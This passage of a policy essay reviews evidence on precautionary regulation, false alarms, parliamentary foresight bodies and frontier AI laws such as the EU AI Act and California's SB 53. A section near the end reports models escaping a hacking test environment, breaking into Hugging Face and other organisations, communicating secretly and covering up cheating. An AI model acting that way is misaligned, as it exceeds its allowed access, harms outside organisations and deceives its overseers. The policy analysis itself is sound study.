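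Counting the harms that a law prevented is even harder. Suppose blinding weapons had a 2 percent chance each year of causing a disaster, and the protocol halved it. The chance of thirty years without a disaster would then be 74 percent, compared with 55 percent if the protocol did nothing. By Bayes's rule, someone who was initially 50 percent confident that the protocol worked should be only about 58 percent confident after thirty years without a disaster. Evidence of changed behaviour, such as a cancelled weapons programme or an experiment stopped on day 13, is more informative than the absence of a disaster.

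### A hundred risks on two continents

Researchers can avoid hand-picked examples by drawing risks at random. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues did this in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005) to test the popular belief that Europe regulates earlier and more strictly than America. Their study is the basis for the statistical chapter of *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), which Wiener co-edited.

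The researchers began with 403 published lists, which named 11,992 risks. They removed risks from other regions, merged duplicates and dropped entries that no law could address, such as a friend not appreciating a gift. From the remaining 2,878 they drew 100 at random. Two researchers then independently judged whether Europe or the United States had stricter rules on each risk in every year from 1970 to 2004. They scored each year +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was, and 0 if the two were tied or the answer was unclear. Where their scores differed, they agreed on a final one. The average was −0.02, or 0.04 after weighting each score by the researchers' confidence in it. Neither figure differs significantly from zero.

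| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Both sides equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Shift towards greater European strictness | 21 |
| Shift towards greater American strictness | 14 |
| Back and forth, or another pattern | 12 |

Twelve of the 33 ties are risks for which the researchers found no information on regulation. Europe became slightly stricter relative to America after about 1990, with the weighted average rising by 0.06 between the first and last five years. That change is smaller than the average difference of 0.10 between the two researchers' own scores, although both saw the same trend.

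The main critic is the political scientist David Vogel, whose book *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) argues that America was more precautionary than Europe until around 1990, when Europe overtook it. He objects that the random sample mixes important risks with trivial ones and includes many that business did not cause. Two other reviewers, Adam Burgess and Bill Durodié, complained that the book containing the sample lost the overall pattern in the details. In *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) reply that Vogel chose his cases without knowing how typical they were. At least 80 of their 100 risks involve business, and only five of those show the complete reversal he describes.

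They are less convincing when they call it highly implausible that weighting risks by importance would change the result. A few risks, such as smoking and air pollution, kill far more people than most of the others together, so an average that counts every risk equally can mislead. Their better answer is that since 1990 America has been stricter than Europe on smoking, air pollution and mad cow disease, while Europe has been stricter on genetically modified food, chemicals and climate change. This pattern fits the book's conclusion that American and European governments both apply precaution to some risks and not others.

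The study has a more basic limitation as evidence about anticipatory law, because it records which side acted first but not when anyone learned of the danger or when people were first harmed. A rule that followed a thousand deaths would count as more precautionary if the other side waited longer. The study also compares rules only as written, and doesn't examine whether officials enforced them or whether the risk proved real.

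### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner's review for the European Environment Agency, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examines whether the warnings proved true. They searched the literature and interviewed experts to compile 88 cases in which somebody had claimed that regulators overreacted. They counted a case as a regulatory false alarm only if regulators had acted and later science gave at least 67 percent confidence that the suspected risk did not exist.

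| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated | 11 | The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| The critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Most of the cases came from a few books and articles by critics of regulation. Such a list should contain an unusually high share of false alarms, so four is surprisingly few.

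The result depends heavily on the definitions, however. Among the 32 cases in which Hansen and Tickner reached a firm verdict on the risk itself, one in eight was a false alarm. If all the unsettled risks proved harmless, and regulators had acted on every one, the share would rise to 36 out of 64, or 56 percent. The test also counted a substance as a real risk if it was hazardous and reached people or the environment, so a very expensive rule against a very small danger could never be a false alarm. Critics of precaution, who according to Cambridge Network see it as a "blunt instrument", often complain about such rules. Some verdicts are debatable too. The list of real risks includes monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that food regulators generally consider safe.

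Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could try. They go too far in concluding that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings. The agency's earlier volume contained only missed warnings its editors had selected, so the two collections cannot show which error is more common. The review also cannot show what share of new warnings will turn out to be true, which a legislature's calculations still lack.

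The four false alarms are more useful as case histories. One began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu strain resembling the one that killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. One of the soldiers died. Until then, every known new strain had led to a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford obtained $135 million from Congress to produce vaccine for the whole population. No epidemic followed. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme because of a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome, which was at least five times as common among vaccinated people. The government later paid $83 million in compensation.

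One adviser had proposed making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The value of this conditional measure depended on how quickly people could be vaccinated once that sign appeared. The director of the Center for Disease Control feared that distribution would take too long. In 1957 doctors had used only about a quarter of the vaccine before massive outbreaks began. The fear was reasonable, but the committee's minutes contain no real discussion of the proposal, and two studies soon suggested that the virus was mild.

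In 1971, after a fungal disease had destroyed much of the previous year's maize, the US Department of Agriculture encouraged farmers to plant more. The disease returned but did far less damage. In 1968, regulators withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon after animal studies suggested harm, but scientists later concluded that irradiated food was safe to eat. In 1977, the United States required a cancer warning on saccharin because it caused bladder tumours in rats. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism in rats did not apply to people.

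Hansen and Tickner find some benefits even in these mistakes. The flu programme led to a national disease surveillance system and research on Guillain-Barré syndrome, and doubts about saccharin encouraged companies to develop other sweeteners. A government could probably have funded the research directly for less money, without exposing 40 million people to the vaccine.

They also suggest that regulators can quickly correct a false alarm. That was true of swine flu, which had not reappeared by the end of the next winter. But American regulators approved no new uses of food irradiation until the early 1980s, and the saccharin warning remained on packets until 2000. Consumers lost relatively little in those years because they could buy other sweeteners, and manufacturers had other ways to keep food clean. A mistaken restriction on a technology without a substitute would do more damage each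 year it stayed in force.

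## What parliamentary foresight bodies have achieved

Chile's amendment on brain data came from a parliamentary committee that studies the future. More than a dozen parliaments now have a similar body, though most of these bodies can only advise.

### From a report to a statute

A foresight report can become law only if someone commissions it, someone with power responds, someone drafts a bill, and a majority passes it. Koskimaa and Raunio (2020), in *Encouraging a longer time horizon*, describe how much of this process happens in Finland. Once in each four-year term, the government publishes a report on the future, on a theme chosen by the prime minister and cabinet. The parliament's Committee for the Future questions dozens of experts and writes a reply, which can include resolutions. If the full parliament approves the resolutions, the government must explain in its annual reports what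 it has done about them. The committee cannot take the process further because it does not handle bills.

The US Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) from 1972 to 1995. The chair of any congressional committee could request a study, and a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, decided whether to go ahead. According to the office's *The OTA Legacy*, a full study took one to two years and went through an advisory panel and outside review before the committee received it. No one was required to respond to the finished study. The office also avoided recommending policies, so a legislator who wanted a bill had to choose the policy and write the text.

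Parliamentary foresight work usually stops before anyone drafts a bill. Raunio's *How to Make Parliaments More Influential in Policymaking* names the executive's firm control of the agenda as a particular obstacle for parliaments. Foresight bodies have even less influence over the agenda than ordinary committees.

The table compares these two bodies with the European Parliament's technology panel (STOA) and the commissioner created by a 2015 Welsh law. None of the four could introduce a bill.

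| | Who chooses the subject | Who must respond | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland's Committee for the Future | The cabinet for the main report; the committee for its own projects | The government, once a year | 17 MPs, 4 clerks and about €70,000 a year for research |
| US Office of Technology Assessment | Committee chairs, the office's board or its director | Nobody | Up to 143 permanent staff, plus contractors; $21.3 million in 1995 |
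| STOA | The panel's members | Nobody | More than two dozen members of the European Parliament and a unit of its research service |
| Future Generations Commissioner for Wales | The commissioner | The public body that receives a recommendation | About £1.5 million a year |

### Influence through people in Finland

Koskimaa and Raunio found that the Finnish committee sent other committees 82 statements from 2000 to 2018, only one of which dealt with legislation, and published 76 reports. In spring 2019 they also interviewed 14 people, mostly current or former committee chairs and senior parliamentary officials. More than a third of the reports were well over 100 pages long, and few MPs had time to read them. The committee's reply to the government usually arrives at the very end of the term, when parliament is busiest. The resolutions are often so general that responsibility for them is spread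 over several ministries.

The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Proactive parliaments* (2025) calls these resolutions "binding requirements", while Koskimaa and Raunio consider them general guidelines at best. The government must report on them but can legitimately ignore the advice. According to an interview in the Rathenau Instituut's *Our foreign partners (6)*, the committee used one resolution to tell the government to base its report on the future more on the ministries' own studies. Previously the prime minister's office had prepared the report alone.

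The committee seems to have had more influence through its members. Four of the six prime ministers appointed between 2000 and the time of the study had served on it, a high proportion for a committee that seats 17 of Finland's 200 MPs at a time. Jyrki Katainen said that his two terms there had significantly affected his later political priorities, and Juha Sipilä started policies on themes he had worked on as a member. But parties may have given committee seats to politicians who were already rising. The interviewees also had reasons to think well of the committee, so their praise is weaker evidence than their doubts about its direct influence.

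*The model for parliaments in the future?* (Arter, 2000) used a questionnaire and interviews with the 17 regular members of Finland's Committee for the Future, and characterised the committee as an agenda-setting body. That may be true, but the committee's influence is hard to separate from that of other groups. *Advancing Future-Orientation in Policymaking* (Koskimaa and Rapeli) attributes Finland's long-term planning to cooperation among parties, interest groups and the civil service.

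The committee's lack of power has helped it survive. In 1999 the parliament's Constitutional Law Committee voted 13 to 4 against making it permanent, and the full parliament overruled that advice by 96 votes to 73. Today nobody has much reason to abolish it, because it takes nothing from other committees and threatens no party. Tynkkynen's insider account, *Resources are scant, but with the right tools we can tackle short-termism*, admits that some MPs regard the committee as second tier.

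### The office that Congress closed

The US Office of Technology Assessment was supposed to give Congress "early indications" of what new technologies would do, but one of its clearest effects on legislation concerned the polygraph, or lie detector, which was already decades old. In 1983 the office reviewed the evidence on polygraphs and found little support for using them to screen employees. The House Committee on Government Operations devoted part of a report on the government's growing use of polygraphs to this study. In 1988 Congress barred most private employers from screening people with polygraphs. The study probably helped, although trade unions had also campaigned for the ban.

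The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?* says the office produced nearly 800 reports, but that they only occasionally had a clear, identifiable impact. In 1989, for example, the office published a study of home copying, but Congress took the text of the Audio Home Recording Act from an industry deal.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* reports that the most frequent complaint against the office was slowness. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said its reports too often arrived well after Congress had made its decisions. Others complained that the office duplicated the work of other agencies. Some Republicans also thought the office was biased, especially after it published a sceptical study of President Reagan's planned missile shield. Three reviewers chosen by the office's director praised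 that study, but critics described the reviewers as unsympathetic to missile defence.

In 1995, as a new Republican majority was cutting the budget, the House voted to move the functions of the Office of Technology Assessment to the Congressional Research Service, with $15 million to pay for them. An attempt to save the office failed in the Senate by 54 votes to 45. COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reported that a conference of the two chambers then agreed to close it altogether. Congress stopped funding the office but never repealed the act that created it, which suggests that a foresight body needs secure funding at least as much as a mandate.

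The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, later took on some of the work and produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. Lateness remained a problem. The director of its technology assessment team told Washington Monthly that the team had probably had limited influence on the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises semiconductor factories, because the team's work came late in the drafting and included little on how to turn ideas into policy.

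The Finnish committee has few enemies and little direct influence, while the American office took on subjects that mattered to powerful people and lost its budget. According to Koskimaa and Raunio, any futures committee can either avoid heated subjects and risk irrelevance, or tackle them and become as partisan as everyone else. The American case only partly supports their view, because Congress might have cut the office's budget even if it had never studied missile defence.

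### A European resolution and a Welsh road

STOA has advised the European Parliament since 1987. In 2016 it published a foresight study on the ethics of robots and other machines that combine software with physical parts. The Parliament's legal affairs committee, which was already working on the subject, proposed a resolution asking for new civil law rules on robotics, and the Parliament adopted it in February 2017 by 396 votes to 123. The resolution did not bind the Commission, which is normally the only body that can propose EU laws. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive on liability for harm involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. The EU did extend its product liability rules to software in 2024, but by then so many people had asked for the change that nobody can attribute it to one study.

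The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 goes further by making long-term thinking a legal duty. Public bodies in Wales, including the Welsh ministers, must set well-being objectives and consider the long-term effects of what they do. The Future Generations Commissioner can review how they do this and make recommendations. A body that receives a recommendation must publish its response and follow it unless it has a good reason not to.

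In the best-known decision linked to the Act, the first minister of Wales refused in June 2019 to build a motorway around Newport that would have cost well over £1 billion. A planning inspector had supported the road, but the commissioner had opposed it. The first minister cited both the cost and the environmental damage, so the Act may have changed his mind or only helped him explain a decision he would have made anyway. In the same year, a High Court judge refused to let campaigners use the Act to challenge a school closure, describing the Act's duties as general and aspirational. The Act's effect therefore seems to depend mainly on whether ministers take it seriously.

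### Committees, summits and declarations

The Finnish model has spread widely. *Parliamentary Committees for the Future* (Aceituno 2025), a United Nations University article, lists 17 futures committees and similar bodies created since 1993. It marks 13 as active, two as disbanded and two as failed. The list is broad enough to include a Scottish think tank and an informal group of British parliamentarians.

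Israel's commissioner for future generations, one of the disbanded bodies, was unusually powerful. From 2001 to 2006, the commissioner could comment on bills and ask for time to prepare an opinion, which gave the office some power to delay legislation. Members of parliament may tolerate a body that writes reports more easily than one that delays their bills.

The committees have also held three world summits. At the first, in Finland in 2022, delegates agreed on eight points for future cooperation. The second, in Uruguay in 2023, drew representatives of 70 countries. The third, in Chile in January 2025, brought together 17 parliamentary delegations to discuss AI, ocean pollution, outer space and digitalisation. The summits' motions, which do not oblige any parliament to pass a law, call on states to strengthen parliaments' capacity for foresight and encourage parliaments to submit reports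 about the future.

The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *The role of parliaments in shaping our digital future* lists committees and research bodies in eight countries under anticipatory governance, but no legislation. The enacted laws in the report, such as South Korea's framework act on AI and Singapore's rules on deepfakes in elections, appear under other headings, and the report credits none of them to a futures committee.

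Chile's Senate is the main exception. Its futures committee can propose legislation, according to ParlAmericas' *Perspectiva de futuro en el trabajo parlamentario*, a briefing for legislators in the Americas. Besides the brain-data amendment, the committee helped pass a 2018 law that created a science ministry, and it made sure the law also provided for a council to present long-term national strategies. Lithuania's committee can propose legislation too, but the Inter-Parliamentary Union's main example of its work is a May 2022 resolution on energy independence. The resolution came three months after Russia invaded Ukraine, so it wasn't an early warning. The energy ministry responded to the resolution by submitting a plan for more efficient public buildings.

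An advisory committee can also struggle to keep up with the bills it receives. In the 2023–2024 session, Paraguay's new committee received 28 bills and government policies for review and gave opinions on nine.

These examples suggest that a committee's influence on legislation depends more on its power over bills than on the quality of its reports. The OECD considered one of the Finnish committee's technology studies among the best in the world, yet that committee has had little effect on legislation. The evidence for Chile is weaker than for Finland because it comes from organisations that promote such committees, not from independent research.

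### What voters reward

A legislator can believe a forecast and still have little reason to act on it. Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) compared US disaster spending with election returns from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness. Doubling relief payments before an election raised the party's share of the vote by about half a percentage point on average. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

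On that estimate, a government that spends $10 million on flood defences saves $150 million, but much of the saving may come after it has left office. If it waits for the flood and pays for repairs, it gains votes. The incentive to prepare is probably even weaker for a new technology, because voters are less familiar with its risks than with floods. Experience of disasters may not increase support for preparation much either, since Americans who live in fire-prone areas or hurricane zones are no keener on preparedness spending than people who have seen few disasters.

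Other evidence is less discouraging. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises a 2022 article by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, argues that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. Both findings could be true, because people may approve of flood defences without choosing a candidate on that basis. *Does it pay to think about the future?* (Lindholm, Rapeli and von Schoultz, 2023) reports that in Finland's 2019 election, where people voted for individual candidates, those who cared more about the future neither gained nor lost votes. Politicians may therefore be freer to act on a warning than the American figures suggest, but have no electoral reason to do so.

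Legislators can also have good reasons to set foresight aside. When Congress was debating whether to create its technology office, the management writer Peter Drucker predicted "a fiasco" because nobody could know the long-term effects of a new technology (Keiper 2005, *Science and Congress*). The record of technology forecasts partly supports him. Legislators may also accept a forecast but doubt that the proposed rule would work, or object to binding later majorities to the judgement of today's experts.

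### Influence that bill counts miss

Defenders of advisory bodies say that most of what these bodies do can't be measured by counting statutes. The American office was designed to inform debate without telling Congress what to decide. Jon Peha of Carnegie Mellon University argued in 2006 that many members want a trustworthy account of the advantages and drawbacks of each option, not a recommendation. Select committees, including the British ones that have reported on AI, likewise inform a debate that the government still controls.

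Good advice can also stop a bill or a bad investment, which a count of new laws would not show. One of the office's supporters in Congress claimed that its warnings about a federal synthetic fuels programme had saved an estimated $60 billion, and that its study of the Social Security Administration's computers had saved $368 million. If the second figure is right, that study alone saved about 17 times the office's final annual budget. But both estimates came from someone trying to defend the office, and they are valid only if Congress would have spent the money without the advice.

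In Finland, much of the Committee for the Future's effect may come from what MPs learn there. Koskimaa and Raunio give the example of a member who hears about environmental risks in the committee and then raises them in the Finance Committee. Counting the Committee for the Future's statements would not capture this influence. Their interviewees also named reports on social welfare, digital education and population whose ideas later appeared in government programmes, sometimes after several years.

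This defence is reasonable, but it can excuse almost any failure, since nobody can prove that a report had no effect on anyone's thinking. A researcher could test it by looking for specific traces, such as a clause that matches a report's proposal, a minister who cites the report when cancelling a project, or members who vote differently after serving on the committee. The polygraph study left such a trace in a committee report, but nobody seems to have looked for traces of most of the other reports.

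### Scientific advice as a constitutional duty

A constitution might require legislators to use expert advice even if they have little incentive to do so. De Montalvo Jääskeläinen (2025), in *Parlamento y ciencia* (Parliament and Science), argues that Spain's already does. Article 9.3 forbids public authorities, including parliament, from acting arbitrarily, and a decision is arbitrary if it lacks adequate reasons. De Montalvo Jääskeläinen concludes that when a law depends on scientific questions, legislators must obtain scientific advice before they pass it. They may reject the advice, but they have to explain why.

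Spain's Constitutional Court has been more cautious, because a statute expresses the will of elected representatives. In a 1999 judgment on assisted reproduction, it said that setting limits for the legislature in such a fast-changing field was not its function, as long as the law respected the constitution. In 2020 it upheld a regional hunting law because the legislature had given a rational explanation, without checking whether the science supported that explanation.

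Italy's Constitutional Court was stricter in judgment 282 of 2002, on a regional law that suspended certain psychiatric treatments. It held that legislators must decide which therapies are appropriate on the basis of current scientific knowledge, as verified by specialised bodies, and not purely by political discretion. The Italian scholar Carlo Casonato calls this a "scientific reserve", but he would confine it to medicine because published research can be wrong or biased. De Montalvo Jääskeläinen would apply it more widely, since a law can be arbitrary even if it harms nobody's right to health.

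De Montalvo Jääskeläinen cites a proposal that would put this into practice with few resources. Parliament would publish a document with each law setting out the reasons for it and the alternatives legislators considered. Parliament would then have to respond to the experts, which nobody had to do for the American office. In Pfizer, the judges held the Council to a similar duty when it departed from its scientific committee's advice.

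The duty would work better against false alarms than against missed warnings. A court can strike down a restriction that has no scientific basis, but it will rarely order a parliament to legislate on a danger that the parliament has ignored. A strict duty could discourage anticipatory laws, because the evidence for a harm that has not yet happened is always incomplete. De Montalvo Jääskeläinen largely avoids this problem by requiring adequate reasons from legislators rather than certainty.

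## Frontier AI laws as a test

Foresight reports seldom lead to statutes, but one in California did so in just over three months. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the report from experts after vetoing SB 1047, and it came out on 17 June 2025. State Senator Scott Wiener (not the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener) then rebuilt a smaller pending bill, SB 53, around its advice, as his press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025) describes. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. The European Union had passed its AI Act the year before, and New York and Illinois followed California.

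All four laws impose duties because of disasters that no AI model has yet caused, which makes them a test of anticipatory law. The first duties on frontier models began only in August 2025, and some will not begin until 2028.

### What the four laws require

The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models started on 2 August 2025. Every provider must document its model, inform businesses that build on it and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), have further duties. They must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.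 It can also tell the provider to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers began in August 2026, a year after the duties.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year. It must also publish a report on each new model before release, and every three months it must send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody's life is in danger. A violation can cost a large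 developer up to $1 million.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to follow California's law closely. As first passed, the act would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act drops that ban and relies on disclosure. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, a stricter deadline than California's, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The duties begin on 1 January 2027.

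Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, it is the first state law to require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028. It also sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

| Provision | Where | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk | California, New York, Illinois | Anticipatory |
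| Providers test for systemic risks and reduce them | EU | Anticipatory |
| Developers report serious incidents | All four | Anticipatory, and a source of evidence for adaptive revision |
| Independent auditors examine large developers every year | Illinois, from 2028 | Anticipatory |
| Employers may not punish staff who report dangers | EU, California, Illinois | Anticipatory |
| A model above the threshold counts as a systemic risk unless its provider shows otherwise | EU | Precautionary, with a trigger based on a forecast |
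| The regulator can have a model restricted or withdrawn | EU | Precautionary, in the form that permits action without requiring it |
| The Commission can change the threshold without a new statute | EU | Adaptive |
| A state department recommends new definitions | California | Adaptive, but the legislature has to act |

The anticipatory provisions in the three states mostly require developers to provide information, so they rest on the same modest forecast as Winter and Bullock's reporting rules. The EU's duty to reduce risks requires more of developers, so it depends more on whether the Act's drafters identified the right risks.

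### What California gave up

SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047 had the same author and both addressed catastrophic risk, but their requirements were very different.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No rule |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Shutdown | Developers had to be able to shut a model down | No rule |
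| Oversight | A new board | Existing agencies |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| Highest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the training computation, or 30 percent for a repeat, where a violation led to harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $100 million to train, the top penalty for a first violation would have been $10 million under SB 1047.

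The precautionary parts of the bill disappeared, and the adaptive parts became weaker too. A draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by rule, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the final law, the state's technology department can only recommend new definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The legislature would then have to pass another statute to adopt them.

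Newsom's position was mixed. In his veto message, he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting but warned that the bill might curtail innovation, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He later said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", a remark that Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes with approval.

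Supporters see the law's narrowness as a strength. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises it for building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. This slightly overstates the case, because the law's central term, catastrophic risk, covers events that have never happened. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

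Critics mainly complain that compliance is hard to verify. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep the promises in their frameworks, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) notes that a company discloses what it intends to do but doesn't have to demonstrate that it can. A large developer could therefore describe a weak safeguard accurately and stay within the law.

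### A forecast in the form of a number

All four laws single out models by the amount of arithmetic used to train them. Developers can estimate this before training starts as roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's systemic-risk duties would cover this model, but the three state laws would not.

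A compute threshold is attractive because legislators can apply it without agreeing on what a model can do. A legislature that writes 10²⁶ operations into a statute is still predicting that models above the threshold may be dangerous, that models below it are not, and that this will stay true until somebody changes the number.

Compute thresholds become a less reliable guide to a model's abilities each year as training methods improve. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, close to the past rate Epoch AI has estimated for language models. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three, which is below even the EU threshold. At that rate, about two years of progress would offset the tenfold gap between the EU and state thresholds.

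DeepSeek's V3 model, the base for the system that surprised the industry in January 2025, is an example of how this can happen. It used about 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same formula, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

Distillation is another way to stay below a compute threshold. A developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, which gives the small model much of the large one's ability. Suppose a small model has 30 billion parameters and is trained on 10 trillion tokens generated by a model with a trillion parameters. Training the small model takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Generating the text takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10²⁵. The AI Act's preamble counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, so the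 total exceeds the EU threshold. If the large model generated only a trillion of the tokens, the total would be 3.8 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold.

La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that SB 53 counts the computation used for later fine-tuning and modification as well as for the original training. This is sensible, because developers now get much of a model's skill from those later stages. But none of the thresholds counts what happens once people start using the model, when they can let it reason for longer, give it tools or run many copies together. According to the state of California, hundreds of agents took part in the year's best-known AI security failure. The computation used to train one of them is a poor measure of what they could do as a group.

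The threshold will also cover too many models. Mondaq's briefing reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will be ordinary products by then. The states' revenue test will exempt small companies from the heaviest duties, including any with a dangerous model.

The EU law provides some ways to correct for a poorly set threshold. The Commission can move it, designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, or accept a provider's evidence that a model above it poses none. California has only its technology department's advice. A compute threshold works tolerably for choosing who files reports, but it would be a bad trigger for a ban, for which a conditional law that tests what the model can do is safer.

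### The containment failures of 2026

In July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment built to measure their hacking skills and then broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had compromised three outside organisations. The details Anthropic released suggest that a misunderstanding with its testing partner left the models with internet access they were not supposed to have.

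These failures were roughly the kind that SB 53's drafters had in mind. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes models that evade their developers' control or carry out cyberattacks on their own. But under its reporting duty, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Another clause covers models that deceive their developers to get around safety controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recounts that the Hugging Face agents communicated secretly and covered up cheating, so that clause might apply, though a company's lawyers could plausibly argue that it doesn't.

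Outsiders cannot easily find out whether anyone filed a report, because the California Legislature exempted such reports from the state's public-records law. The public learned about both cases because the companies chose to publish them.

Lawmakers therefore foresaw the type of harm but misjudged which events would be informative. Most of the evidence about rare disasters comes from near misses. Suppose 30 escapes happen each year and one in 300 injures somebody. A regulator told only about injuries would receive an average of one report a decade. If it were told about every escape, it would have 30 cases to study in the first year and might notice that many began with the same badly configured test environment.

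The EU's rules, as written, may work better than California's. The EU code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, asks for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is hurt. However, the Act's duties apply to models on the European market, so a developer might argue that they do not cover an unreleased model in a laboratory. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May with much the same definition as California's, weeks before the disclosures made that definition look too narrow.

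California's attorney general sued OpenAI under existing law in November over the Hugging Face attack, KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) reports. Dickinson could fairly cite the suit as evidence that general law can apply to a new technology without a special statute. But the suit came four months after the disclosure, and it can only deal with an attack that has already happened.

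OpenAI now wants California to widen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company proposed compulsory monitoring of models during training and testing, for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. The company had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. Its proposal would close the gap that its own models exposed, but it is so closely based on that incident that it might not cover different ones.

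The fullest review of SB 53 so far is *Trust but Verify* (2026), which Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven colleagues wrote for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They see the law as a way out of the "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and too late, because it produces evidence for later laws. They want California to increase the supply of qualified evaluators, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over developing its successors.

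Several people who worked on the Carnegie review also helped to design the approach it assesses. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the 2025 expert report and now works for Anthropic. The review's general approval of SB 53 is therefore weak evidence that the law works. Its list of the law's gaps deserves more weight, and it matches what the summer's incidents showed.

### Attempts to override or postpone the laws

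On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state laws. New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act later that month, and the Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously the following May.

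An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin argues that overriding state AI laws takes an act of Congress, and that the votes for one are unlikely to appear after the November 2026 elections. The usual complaint against state laws, that companies face fifty different rulebooks, is also weaker here because the three states have copied one another so closely that OpenAI calls the result the beginnings of a de facto national framework. Lawsuits remain a real threat to these laws.

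In Europe the pressure came from the Commission, which had proposed the AI Act. In November 2025 it put forward the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital rules that would postpone the Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or loan requests. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed to move the duties due in August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

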